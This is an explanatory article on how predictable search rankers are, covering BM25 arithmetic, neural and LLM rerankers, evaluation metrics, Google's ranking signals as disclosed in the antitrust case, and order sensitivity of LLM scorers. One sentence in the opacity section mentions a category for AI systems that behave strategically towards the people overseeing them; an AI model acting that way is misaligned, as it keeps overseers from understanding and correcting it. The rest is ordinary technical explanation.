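# Predicting how language-model search rankers respond to specific inputs: opacity, human testing, interpretability and audits

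## How search rankers work and what it means to predict one

A search ranker orders documents, products or posts for a query or a user. Web search engines, online shops and social media feeds use rankers, and so do AI assistants that look things up before they answer. For decades, most rankers used formulas people wrote, which scored a page largely by counting the query's words in it. Since about 2019, developers have moved much of this work to neural networks built on language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text. The order of the results then depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights.

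The change improved search results on average, but it also made it much harder to predict which document a ranker will put first for a given query and set of documents, and what would happen if somebody changed a word. Engineers want to predict this so that they can catch bad results before users see them, while shops and publishers care because their income depends on where they appear. How well anyone can predict it depends on the kind of ranker and on what counts as a prediction.

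### From a query to a list of results

Nearly all large search systems work in two stages, which Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025) call "retrieve-then-rerank" in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*. A fast program, the retriever, searches the whole collection, which may hold billions of documents, and picks out several hundred or several thousand candidates. A slower and more accurate program, the reranker, then scores and sorts only those candidates. Systems split the work this way because a model that needs a full pass through a neural network for every document cannot process billions of them while somebody waits.

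Predicting where a document will end up therefore requires predicting both whether the retriever puts it on the short list and where the reranker then places it. Even a good reranker cannot rank a document that the retriever missed.

### A ranker that anyone can work out on paper

The best-known retriever is BM25, a formula that grew out of research at City University in London in the 1980s and 1990s. It scores a document by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. It remains in wide use because, as Lù (2024) notes in *BM25S*, it needs no training, works across languages and runs fast. Several versions exist. The one in Lucene, a widely used open-source search library, is

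$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{q \in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f(q,D)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(q)=\ln\left(\frac{N-n(q)+0.5}{n(q)+0.5}+1\right)$$

Here *Q* is the query and *D* the document. The count *f(q,D)* is the number of times the word *q* occurs in the document, |*D*| is the document's length in words, and *L* is the average length in the collection. *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n(q)* the number that contain the word. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is large for rare words and small for common ones. The fraction beside it rises from zero towards one as the word repeats, so no word can contribute more than its IDF. The engineer sets *k*₁, which controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and *b*, which controls how much the score is lowered for long documents. Xu and colleagues give the usual ranges as 1.2 to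 2.0 for *k*₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for *b*.

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 short notices with an average length of 8 words. Ten of them contain "bicycle" and fifty contain "repair". With *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, the IDF of "bicycle" is 4.56 and that of "repair" is 2.99. A user searches for "bicycle repair", and two of the notices are these:

- Notice A: "Bicycle shop with new and used bicycle parts"
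- Notice B: "Repair your own bicycle at home this weekend"

Both notices have exactly 8 words, so the length correction drops out and the bottom of each fraction is the number of times the word appears plus 1.2. Notice A contains "bicycle" twice and "repair" never, so it scores 4.56 × 2/3.2 = 2.85. Notice B contains each word once, so it scores 4.56 × 1/2.2 = 2.07 for "bicycle" and 2.99 × 1/2.2 = 1.36 for "repair", a total of 3.43, and ranks first.

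If the owner of notice A adds one word, the notice grows to 9 words and the constant 1.2 in its fractions rises to 1.31.

| Notice | From "bicycle" | From "repair" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, unchanged | 2.07 | 1.36 | 3.43 |
| A, unchanged | 2.85 | 0 | 2.85 |
| A plus "repair" | 2.75 | 1.29 | 4.04 |
| A plus "bicycle" | 3.17 | 0 | 3.17 |
| A plus "maintenance" | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |

Adding "repair" moves notice A to the top. Adding another "bicycle" helps too little, and the owner would need three more of them to pass notice B. Adding "maintenance" lowers the score, although most people would say it makes the notice a better answer to the query. (A new "repair" also raises the number of notices containing that word from 50 to 51, which shifts the scores by less than 0.01.) Someone with a pocket calculator can work all of this out before using the search engine.

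Lù uses the same property to make search faster. A BM25 score is a sum with one term for each query word, and each term depends only on that word, the document and some counts for the collection. While building the index, Lù's program therefore calculates what each word in the vocabulary would add to each document's score and stores the results in a finite table. It can then score any query by looking up the rows for the query's words and adding them.

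Large systems are a little harder to predict, even when the formula stays the same. *Hierarchical BM25* (Deshpande and Sundararaman, 2026) reports that a plain BM25 index of a billion documents takes up about 400 gigabytes, and that a search reading it from disk takes 4 to 12 seconds. The paper's system sorts the documents into about a thousand groups by topic and searches only the groups that look promising for the query. Every score it returns is the true BM25 score, but documents in skipped groups get no score, so predicting a result list requires applying the rule for choosing groups as well as the formula. In a test with 500,000 documents, visiting 5 to 10% of the groups recovered between 0.83 and 0.92 of the result score of a full search.

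### Rankers that learn from examples

The "maintenance" row shows the main weakness of BM25, the lexical gap, which means that a document can answer a query well without using the query's words. Engineers first tried to get round this by adding more evidence. In learning to rank, people design signals, and a program learns from human judgements how to combine them. A signal is a number computed for a document, such as its BM25 score, its length or the number of links pointing to it. LambdaMART, which combines signals through many small decision trees, was an industry standard for years. A person still defines each signal in such a system, and Google built much of its ranking on signals of this kind.

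Dense retrieval uses no hand-made signals. A neural network, the encoder, turns each document and the query into vectors of the same length, typically lists of 768 numbers. The score is a simple measure of how closely the two vectors align. Training moves the vectors of texts with related meanings closer together, so a search for "computer" can find a page about a "PC". The system computes the document vectors ahead of time and encodes only the query when it arrives, which makes dense retrieval fast enough for the first stage. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of the 768 numbers. A related method, learned sparse retrieval, uses a much longer vector with one position for each word in the vocabulary and zeros in nearly all of them. A person can see from this vector which words the model gave weight to for a document, but not why.

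A cross-encoder joins the query and one document into a single text and runs it through a network that outputs a relevance score. The network's representation of each word in the document can depend on every word in the query and every other word in the document. This makes cross-encoders accurate, but too slow to score more than a short list of documents. An engineer can compute all of BM25's word scores in advance, and half of the work for dense retrieval, but none of a cross-encoder's score can be computed until both the query and the document are known. BERT, the language model behind many cross-encoders, accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a common method for long documents is to cut them into passages of fixed length and use the score of the best one. Adding a sentence near the top of a page can then change where every later passage begins and ends.

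LLM rerankers give the short list to a large language model. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, sort them by how many candidates the model sees at once:

- A pointwise reranker handles each document separately. In one version the prompt asks whether the document is relevant, and the score is 1 plus the probability of "Yes" if the model answers yes, or 1 minus the probability of "No" if it answers no. An 80% "Yes" scores 1.8 and a 70% "No" scores 0.3.
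- A pairwise reranker asks which of two documents is the better one. A document earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. With 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs, so many systems compare only some of them. The answers can also contradict each other, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.
- A listwise reranker puts many candidates into one prompt, and the model writes out their order. If the list is too long for the prompt, the system works through it in overlapping windows. Sometimes the model leaves a document out.

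A prediction must account for more when more documents share a prompt. Abdallah and colleagues rate sensitivity to the candidates' input order as low for pointwise methods, medium for pairwise and high for listwise.

Recent listwise rerankers write out some reasoning before they rank. *Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the same language model. The first receives the question with up to 50 candidates and writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The second processes the question, candidates and reasoning, and the system scores each candidate by how heavily the model weighs it when processing the reasoning, a weighting called attention. The scores come from only two of the model's attention units, out of 1,152 in the version with 4 billion weights. On average over nine benchmarks, this version scored about 12 points higher than the retriever's original order, and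 a version with 0.6 billion weights beat rival rerankers with 32 billion.

Even two units out of 1,152 may be hard for a person to follow, because what they do depends on everything the layers below them have computed and on the reasoning text that the model writes anew for each question.

Replacing the formula with learned weights makes scores harder to explain, which the averages don't show. An engineer can explain each of BM25's two settings in a sentence, but can't do the same for any of the 340 million weights in the version of BERT that Abdallah and colleagues tested. The score also no longer splits into one contribution per word, so the effect of adding a word depends on the rest of the text. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) note in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* that one can trace a BM25 score to word statistics, while neural rankers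 are mostly black boxes. They analyzed three cross-encoders of the same general design and found that two build up evidence that a document is relevant, while the third seems to work from evidence that it is not.

### How researchers score a ranking

The usual measure of a ranker's quality is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. It runs from 0 to 1, and papers often multiply it by 100. People first grade each document for relevance to the query, for instance from 0 (useless) to 3 (perfect). Each result then earns its grade divided by a discount that grows with its position *i*:

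$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\text{grade}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Dividing this total by the total for the best possible order gives nDCG@10.

For example, a ranker might order a query's only five results so that their grades are 2, 3, 0, 1, 0. Dividing each grade by the discount for its position (1, 1.58, 2, 2.32 and 2.58) gives a total of 2 + 1.89 + 0 + 0.43 + 0 = 4.32. The best order would be 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, with a total of 4.76, so the nDCG@10 is 4.32/4.76, or 0.91. Swapping the top two results would raise it to 0.99, whereas swapping the third and fourth would raise it only to 0.92, because mistakes near the top lower the score more.

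Swapping the third and fifth results would not change the score, since both have grade 0. More than one order can therefore produce a score of 0.91, even for a single query, and published scores are averages over many queries. The number of queries can still be small. One standard test that Abdallah and colleagues used, from a 2019 web search competition, has 43. Averages can also differ greatly between collections. A reranker named MonoT5-3B scored 71.8 on that test, 80.7 on a collection about Covid, and 32.4 on Touché, a collection that asks for arguments on disputed questions.

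### Why people cannot see how a ranker works

In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity in algorithms because each calls for a different remedy. The first is secrecy, when a company or state keeps the workings to itself. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code. The third is machine learning at scale, which works in ways that are hard for anyone to follow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies these categories to AI governance and adds three more, including one for systems that behave strategically towards the people overseeing them.

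Publishing a ranker removes the secrecy around it, and training or hired experts make up for a lack of expertise, but neither does much about the difficulty caused by the model's scale. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a person may be fully competent to understand a model in principle and still fail in practice, simply because it has too many weights to examine.

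The research models above are a good test of this because the other two sources of opacity are absent. Yan and colleagues published their code and models. Vast and colleagues are specialists with complete access to the cross-encoders they studied, yet they still describe the inner workings of such models as poorly understood. With a secret BM25 ranker, by contrast, outsiders could not check the scores, but the owner could explain every one. From here on, "opacity" means that even people with full access to a model lack a description they can follow from input to output.

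### Three things one might predict

People who say that they can, or cannot, predict a ranker may have quite different tasks in mind.

One task is to predict how good a ranker's results will be on average over many future queries. Benchmarks are designed for this, and they do it reasonably well as long as the future queries resemble the test queries, but the two can differ. Abdallah and colleagues built a set of queries about matters too recent to appear in the models' training data, and found that strong results on familiar queries did not reliably carry over to the new ones.

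Another task is to predict the effect of a change to the ranker. Scott Huffman, then the engineering director in charge of search evaluation at Google, explained the difficulty with a made-up proposal to move every page whose title starts with the letter T up three places. The engineer proposing it has several real queries where it improves the results. In *Search evaluation at Google*, Huffman (2008) wrote that the change probably does help a few queries but would surely make results worse over a representative sample. Almost any change to a search engine makes many searches better and some worse, so Google measures the overall effect. The result also depends on how the queries are sampled. Google once tested a more aggressive use of synonyms, which looked quite positive on a plain sample of the affected queries. A sample weighted by how much the change would matter to users showed that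 it went much too far, treating "small" and "big" as synonyms in Chinese.

An average effect can hide large changes in both directions, even when the ranker is fully transparent. Lù tested BM25 with different settings on fifteen public collections. Lowering *k*₁ from 1.5 to 0.9 and *b* from 0.75 to 0.4 raised the average nDCG@10 from 39.7 to 41.1. The score rose from 48.1 to 63.8 on the fact-checking collection FEVER but fell from 49.3 to 40.8 on ArguAna, a collection of arguments.

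The remaining task is to predict the ranker's output for a single input, which consists of a specific query and specific documents in a specific order. A shop owner deciding whether to reword a listing needs two such predictions, one for each wording. Success at the other two tasks isn't enough to make these predictions. A company may know its ranker's average quality to a tenth of a point, and know that last month's update improved it, but still have no idea what the ranker will do with a new query.

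### Why running a ranker is not the same as predicting it

Advance prediction means saying what a ranker will output for a specific input without running it on that input. Anyone with access to the ranker can instead run it on the query and documents and observe the output, as engineers do all the time. That is enough if the query is known and the documents stay the same, but it doesn't show what the ranker would output if the query were slightly different or a document had one more sentence.

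BM25's formula supports statements about inputs that nobody has scored. Adding a word that is not in the query never raises a notice's score, and "bicycle" cannot contribute more than 4.56, however often it appears. Working out notice A's score by hand was only a slow run of BM25 and did not require statements like these. Multiplying out the 340 million weights of a BERT cross-encoder by hand would likewise produce one score, but no statement about other inputs.

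Prediction is also a matter of degree. Someone who has worked with a cross-encoder for months can probably guess better than chance which of two documents it will rank higher, but has no way to tell which of those guesses will be wrong.

Prediction matters largely because the possible inputs do not form a fixed list that an engineer could run in full and store the results. Google has long said that 15% of its daily searches are ones it has never seen before, a figure that Search Engine Land's *Google reaffirms 15% of searches are new, never been searched before* traces back to 2013. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) reports that the share was 25% in 2007 and that Google repeated the 15% figure in 2022. If that share still holds, Google's total for 2025, given in Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*, implies roughly two billion new searches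 a day. Huffman concluded in 2008 that Google can never measure anything close to all the queries it will get, so it has to sample. The total has kept growing since, and Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, reported that Google's searches were at an all-time high, mainly because of its new AI features.

The results for an old query can also change when new documents are added. Suppose the owner of notice A has added three more mentions of "bicycle", and A now leads notice B by 3.49 to 3.43. Then 400 new notices of about average length join the collection, all containing "bicycle" but not "repair". Because "bicycle" is now more common, its IDF drops from 4.56 to 1.23. Notice A now scores 0.94 and notice B scores 2.07, so B ranks above A although nobody has edited either of them. Anyone who has the new counts can calculate this change for BM25. But when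 a new document reaches a listwise reranker's short list, it becomes part of the prompt the model uses to rank the others, and no formula gives its effect on them.

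## Google's hand-built signals and its learned ranking models

Google's search engine combines many signals that engineers built by hand with a few that neural networks produce. Google keeps the details secret, but the antitrust case *United States v. Google* made some of them public. In October 2023 Pandu Nayak, the vice president in charge of search quality, testified for a day on how ranking works. In early 2025, while the two sides argued over remedies, Nayak and another engineer, Hyung-Jin (HJ) Kim, explained more in two calls, and notes of the calls became court exhibits.

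Nayak outlined the system in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023). For each query, the system retrieves tens of thousands of documents from Google's index of hundreds of billions, cuts these to several hundred with quick scoring, and then applies its best scoring functions to pick the ten or so that the user sees. Hand-built signals do most of the cutting, and the neural networks mostly rescore the remaining documents.

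### Signals that engineers can adjust

Google's engineers hand-craft almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank, which are neural networks, according to the notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). They take something measurable about a page, look at data on it, and fit a curve, often a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and climbs fastest at its midpoint). In the extreme case, an engineer picks the midpoint by eye. For most signals, a regression (a standard statistical method for fitting curves) sets the midpoint from page content, users' clicks and raters' labels. Hand-crafted signals still depend on data, but a person chose what each one measures and can plot its whole curve.

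One basic signal in Kim's account is how long users stayed on a page before going back to the results. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the curve has its midpoint at 30 seconds and a steepness of 0.1. A page where people stay 20 seconds scores 0.27, and one where they stay 60 seconds scores 0.95. If engineers decide these scores are too high, they can move the midpoint to 60 seconds. The first page then scores 0.02 and the second 0.50, and they can work out the new score for any other page without running a search.

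Google computes topicality, its measure of how well a page fits the query, mainly from clicks like these, the text of links pointing to the page, and the words on the page. Page quality, another major signal, is mostly the same for every query, so engineers can usually look it up before anybody searches.

A third, Navboost, is a table of how often users clicked each document for each query over the past 13 months. Google keeps separate versions for different places and for phones and desktop computers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), which covers the afternoon of Nayak's testimony, includes an internal newsletter's example of why: desktop users who searched for "Norton Pub" wanted the publishing company, while phone users wanted a pub called Norton, and which pub depended on where they were. Predicting Google's results therefore requires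 knowing the user's device and location as well as the query and the documents.

Kim said Google built signals this way so that it would know what to fix if anything broke. Kim thought Microsoft's machine-learned systems for its Bing search engine were so complex that its engineers struggled to find the part that needed fixing. Nayak gave the same reason for Google's approach in court, saying that engineers wanted to understand the system for "when things went wrong, which they reliably did".

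Both engineers were describing repairs after a failure, not predictions made in advance. Around 2008, years before Google used neural networks in ranking, it had a huge problem with content farms, companies that paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. One of Google's signals judged a page partly by how many other pages linked to it, and the farms did well on that signal. Engineers understood the signal, but Google needed a new team and new signals to deal with the farms.

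### What a monotonic score guarantees

The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) records Nayak's explanation of how Google combines its signals. Google takes the logarithms of more than 100 raw signals, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up to form a smaller number of top-level signals, which produce a total score for each page. Engineers design the signals to be monotonic, which means that raising a signal always pushes a page's ranking in the same direction. For example, better page quality never hurts a page's ranking, though the amount it helps may vary.

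A made-up score with three signals shows what this is worth:

$$\text{score}=2\ln(\text{match})+1.5\ln(\text{quality})+0.5\ln(\text{links})$$

| Page | Match | Quality | Links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 3 | 20 | 7.30 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 10 | 7.15 |
| D with better quality | 6 | 6 | 10 | 7.42 |
| D with a better match but lower quality | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7.12 |

Raising page D's quality from 5 to 6 moves it above page C. Even someone who didn't know the three weights could have predicted that the change wouldn't lower D's score. If the other pages stay the same, it can't lower D's position either. This holds for every page and query, including untested ones.

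Someone who knows the weights can also calculate how much a change in one signal will change the score. Raising a page's quality from 5 to 6 adds 0.27, whatever its other signals are. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of links, doubling the links adds 0.35 whether a page starts with 10 or 10,000. Each additional link therefore adds less than the one before.

The guarantee covers a change in one signal, but an edit to a page often changes several. In the last row, the owner of page D has added a long section that improves the match with the query but makes the page worse overall. One signal went up and another went down, so monotonicity doesn't determine whether the score rises or falls, and the weights are needed to find that it drops slightly.

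During the call, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google and opened an internal debugging screen. It showed how the system had expanded the query, such as by turning "umass" into "University of Massachusetts". Below that, a table listed the ten results with their top-level signals and total scores. Engineers can also compare any two results signal by signal. The screen covers only a search that has already run, so it doesn't predict anything by itself, but when a score is a sum, an engineer who sees that one page trails another by 0.2 knows how much any one signal would have to rise to close the gap.

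### Why a learned function gives no such guarantee

A neural network can learn to reward a signal in some situations and punish it in others. Take a tiny network with two units that receives a page's match *m* and quality *q*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}=\max(0,\,m+q)-2\max(0,\,m+q-1)$$

| | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| *m* = 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

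Raising quality from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the score of a page that matches the query poorly but subtracts 0.4 from the score of one that matches it fairly well. Training can produce a dip like this if the examples happen to contain one. Anyone can find the dip in a two-unit network by looking at the formula, but when a network has millions of weights, engineers mostly find dips by running it, and they can't test every possible input.

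Engineers could restore the guarantee by forbidding negative weights, but the network could not then learn real patterns of this kind, such as a signal that helps only up to a point. For networks that read text, monotonicity also has no meaning for a change of wording, because sentences cannot be ranked from low to high the way levels of quality can.

### RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed

RankBrain, launched in 2015, was Google's first neural network for ranking. It turns the words of a query and a document into vectors and estimates how relevant the document is. If it has learned that a page answers one query, it tends to score that page well for another query that uses a synonym. It ignores word order, so it represents "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically. Running it takes a lot of computation, and Google applies it only to the top 20 or 30 documents, so it can't directly raise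 a page that earlier stages ranked 50th.

DeepRank uses BERT and accounts for word order and context. In court, Nayak gave the example of the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Google used to show a page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it showed a page from the US health department on whether a friend or relative can pick up a patient's prescription. The difference depends on the words "for someone", which would matter much less in many other queries.

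It is hard to predict which other queries will get this treatment. When a government lawyer asked in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia what DeepRank had learned, Nayak said it had learned something about language and the world, but that he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement". Google had the same trouble with the simpler RankBrain. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Paul Haahr* (2016) reported that Haahr, a senior ranking engineer, had told a conference that Google did not fully understand RankBrain, though the remark was partly a joke. Google also retrains RankBrain regularly to handle new events, so what engineers learn about its behavior may go out of date.

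RankEmbed works mainly at an earlier stage, as a dense retriever that adds a few documents to the ones that word matching finds. According to the notes of Nayak's call, it is extremely fast and works well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. In 2023, however, Nayak had testified that the version with BERT helped rare queries in particular. Neither account includes figures, but both can be true if RankEmbed finds good pages for many rare queries that word matching handles badly and does poorly on other rare queries.

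The hand-built signals also have the least data for rare queries. A witness told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that Navboost has only "scraps of data" for queries that Google has seen a few times, and none for a new query. Nayak said that language understanding, which the neural networks provide, is crucial for such queries. Engineers most need predictions for these queries because they have no past results to look at, but the queries depend most on the neural networks, which are the hardest parts of the system to predict.

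### Keeping the networks inside a larger formula

Google has responded by treating each network's output as one more signal. When the judge asked how the models work together, Nayak said that Google had not turned its ranking over to them. Their outputs go into a ranking function that engineers understand, where other signals such as page quality can outweigh them. This leaves Google with what he called "a modicum of control".

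The government's lawyer then brought up a 2019 presentation with a slide on whether Google was turning ranking over entirely to deep learning. The answer on the slide was no, because deep learning was "still a black box", and the slide also mentioned "various protections to limit model". Nayak agreed with the decision, saying it was "risky for Google -- or for anyone else, for that matter" to hand everything to such a system end to end, because this "makes it very hard to control".

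The slide did not describe the protections, but a simple one would be a cap. If DeepRank could add at most 0.5 to a page's score in the example above, it could put either page C or page D first, because their scores are 0.15 apart. A page with a score of 6.50 would stay behind page C, however highly DeepRank rated its text. Engineers could then predict the order of pages whose scores are far apart without understanding the network. But they couldn't predict the order of pages with close scores, and a tighter cap would give up more of DeepRank's benefit.

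Google has also tried to make the networks' output easier to interpret. According to the January notes, engineers found that they could break DeepRank's output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining the two sets gave better results than before. Kim said that eDeepRank does something similar to make such signals more transparent, but did not know the details. Such a breakdown is plausible, since researchers outside Google have found something like a term-matching formula inside a neural ranker.

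If this works well, an engineer looking at a surprising result could see that, say, DeepRank's estimate of topicality caused it. That would help more with repairs than with prediction, because the network still has to be run on a new text before anyone knows what estimate it will give. The notes also don't record how much of DeepRank's output the components account for. Even if they covered 95% of it, the other 5% could decide which of two similar pages comes first.

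### The 2015 guessing test

In *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines*, Clark (2015) reported for Bloomberg that Google asked search engineers to look at some pages and guess which one its search engine would rank on top. The engineers were right 70% of the time, and the RankBrain model was right 80%.

This is close to a test of advance prediction. The engineers were predicting a system that consisted mostly of hand-built signals, some of which they may have written, and they were still wrong three times in ten. One likely reason is that they were judging by eye. They couldn't see a page's click history or its links by reading it, and knowing the formula is of little use without those numbers.

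The 70% figure is hard to judge because the article leaves out details such as how many pages there were to choose from. A random guess would be right 50% of the time with two pages but only 10% of the time with ten. The gap between the engineers and RankBrain is also hard to judge without the number of trials. If each had 100 separate trials, a gap of 10 points or more would arise by chance about one time in ten even if they were equally good. With 1,000 trials each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

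It is also unclear how much of the engineers' score came from their expertise. People who simply picked the most useful page might have done almost as well, but the article mentions no such comparison group. RankBrain's 80% is even harder to interpret, because RankBrain was already part of Google's search engine when the article appeared. If it influenced the rankings used in the test, it was partly predicting its own output. Even if it did predict better than the engineers, running it would not have explained to them why the search engine ranked pages as it did.

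The test covered only the top result. A shop owner may want to predict how adding a sentence would affect a page ranked eighth, which is probably harder.

### How far to trust these accounts

The 2025 notes are summaries, not transcripts, and the published versions are partly redacted. The participants were the two engineers, an academic expert, consultants, and lawyers for Google, including some from the firm that defended it at the trial. Nobody from the Justice Department was on either call. Google had a reason to present its signals as simple curves, because it was resisting proposals that would make it share data with competitors, and both sets of notes contain arguments that competitors could use such data to copy its work. Kim said several times that signals would be easy to reverse engineer, and Nayak said that a few hundred queries with their results would be enough to approximate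 some of them.

Google's interests had been different at the 2023 trial. It argued there that machine learning and large language models had made user data less important (Fortune, 2023), so it had a reason to stress the neural networks. Nayak nevertheless described the basic design in much the same way on both occasions.

Better evidence comes from an email thread among Google's engineers that predates the lawsuit and later became an exhibit, Grushetsky (2019), *Re: thought for the holidays*. One reply lists reasons why engineers often preferred their own "artisanal" ranking systems to a deep network. They wanted to anticipate errors and to make narrow changes with predictable effects that did not reshuffle many other results. The reply was not written for a judge, and it fits what Kim said six years later. It shows that the engineers valued predictability, but not how predictable their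 systems were.

Kim's claim that almost every signal is hand-crafted also doesn't account for how much each signal affects the ranking. RankBrain was one of hundreds of signals in 2015, and within months it was the third most important, according to Greg Corrado, a Google researcher whom Clark interviewed. Kim's two exceptions don't include RankEmbed, which Nayak's notes describe as one of Google's main signals trained with language models. A few learned signals could decide the order of a large share of closely scored results, even if the other hundred signals are easy to interpret.

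### What the learned models add, and where Google is heading

Google accepted this loss of clarity because the networks made its results better. Nayak called RankBrain the biggest single improvement in search quality he could remember, and DeepRank the biggest since. Corrado told Clark that turning off RankBrain would hurt users as much as forgetting to serve half of Wikipedia's pages.

Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* reproduces a slide from the trial that illustrates what models can learn that engineers would miss. Click data showed that pages with "dvm" in the title, for "doctor of veterinary medicine", ranked too low when a query began with "dr". A set of 15,000 rater-judged queries contained a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million. An engineer could write a rule for this case, but not for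 the huge number of similar cases that nobody has noticed.

In December 2018 the engineer Eric Lehman started the email thread by predicting that a deep learning system would clearly outperform the relevance algorithms Google had built over 20 years. He thought this was nearly certain within five years and possible within six months. His prediction covered only relevance, meaning whether a document and a query are about the same thing, and he thought machine learning was much less suitable for other parts of ranking. BERT had just replaced nearly all the earlier work of the team that picks out direct answers to questions, and Lehman saw little reason why web ranking should be different.

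By January 2025 Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, including retrieval, ranking and the results page, with large language models in a bigger role, according to the U.S. Department of Justice notes of Nayak's call. One concern was how long such models take to run. How much predictability Google would lose depends on the design. If a language model supplies another signal, engineers can still add up the signals and keep the guarantees that come with the sum. If the model orders the results itself, the debugging screen would have no separate contributions to show.

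GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (May 2026) reported that Google was merging AI with traditional web search. The new search box expands for longer queries and accepts pictures, videos and files. Olson's *Google's AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out* (2026) reported that Google called this its biggest change to the search box in more than 25 years. A long question or a new photograph is less likely than a two-word query to have a click history, so Google probably relies more on learned models to rank results for these searches.

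## What happens when the same candidates are reordered or reworded

When a language model ranks search results itself, it processes the candidates as one long text, and their order in that text can change the ranking. A hand-built score such as BM25 is the same for a document wherever it sits in the index. Reordering the candidates is a useful test of predictability because the query and the documents stay exactly the same.

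### Scoring 20 documents in one prompt

Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, measured order dependence in a type of LLM reranker that gives every document its own score. BM25 first finds 100 documents, and a program splits them into five groups of 20. Each prompt contains one group, the query and instructions, and ends with an answer form that has one slot per document for a relevance grade from 0 to 3.

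The program reads the probability the model gives to each grade at each slot and calculates the average grade, without the model writing any text. For example, probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 give an average of 1.9, which the program divides by 3 to get a score of 0.63. One run of the model yields 20 scores, and the program finally sorts all 100 documents by score.

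The instructions tell the model to grade each document independently, but nothing in the calculation enforces this. The slots come after all 20 documents, so the probabilities at any slot can depend on every document and its position. In an untrained model, position and group number explained less than a fifth of the variation in a document's score between shuffles. The rest probably came mostly from which other documents shared the prompt, so a simple correction for position would not help much.

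The researchers split each score into two parts:

$$f(x,\pi)=\mu(x)+\delta(x,\pi)$$

Here *x* is the query with its candidates, and *π* is the order of the candidates. The order-average *μ* is a document's mean score over all possible orders. The residual *δ* is the amount one order adds to or subtracts from that mean, and it averages to zero over all orders. Someone who knew every document's order-average could still predict the ranking wrongly when the residuals are larger than the gaps between those averages.

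A made-up example with three documents shows how this happens:

| Order in the prompt | Score of E | Score of F | Score of G | Ranking | Kept if 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, F, G | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 | E, F, G | E, F |
| G, E, F | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.53 | E, G, F | E, G |
| F, G, E | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.46 | F, E, G | E, F |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.48 | E, F, G | E, F |

Document F averages 0.55 over these three orders. Its residual is −0.15 when it is listed last and +0.15 when it is listed first, which is enough to move it from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

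### An index of order sensitivity

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. As Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Rank?*, it is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. Frohmann and colleagues rank each query's candidates under ten random orders, take the mean tau over all pairs of rankings, and convert it into an index:

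$$\tau\text{-PSI}=\frac{1-\text{mean }\tau}{2}$$

In the example, the first two rankings disagree only about F and G, so their tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The first and third disagree only about E and F, which also gives 0.33. The second and third agree only that E ranks above G, which gives −0.33. The mean is 0.11 and the index is 0.44. If there are no ties, the index is the average share of document pairs that swap places between two random input orders. It is 0 for a ranker that ignores input order and 0.5 for one whose rankings are unrelated.

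Ten orders are a tiny sample of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders of twenty documents. A computer trying a billion orders every second would need 77 years to test them all for a single query. Random samples give a good estimate of how much a ranking typically changes, but they can easily miss the order that would change it most.

### Equal quality with different results

Frohmann and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in five ways and tested the resulting scorers on 18 collections. The five performed almost equally well, with average nDCG@10 between 0.449 and 0.459. The researchers then set a cutoff score for each collection, as a legal search tool might to select documents for a lawyer to review, and checked whether the same documents passed when they reshuffled the candidates. The overlap, which is the number of documents kept both times divided by the number kept at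 least once, ranged from 0.66 for the least stable scorer to 0.84 for the most stable.

The quality score doesn't reflect this difference, partly because nDCG@10 depends only on the grades of the top ten documents and their order, while a cutoff depends on the scores themselves. Suppose raters gave document E a grade of 3, and F and G a grade of 1 each. The first two rankings in the example then both have a perfect nDCG@10 of 1, but F passes the cutoff only in the first and G only in the second, so a lawyer would receive different documents.

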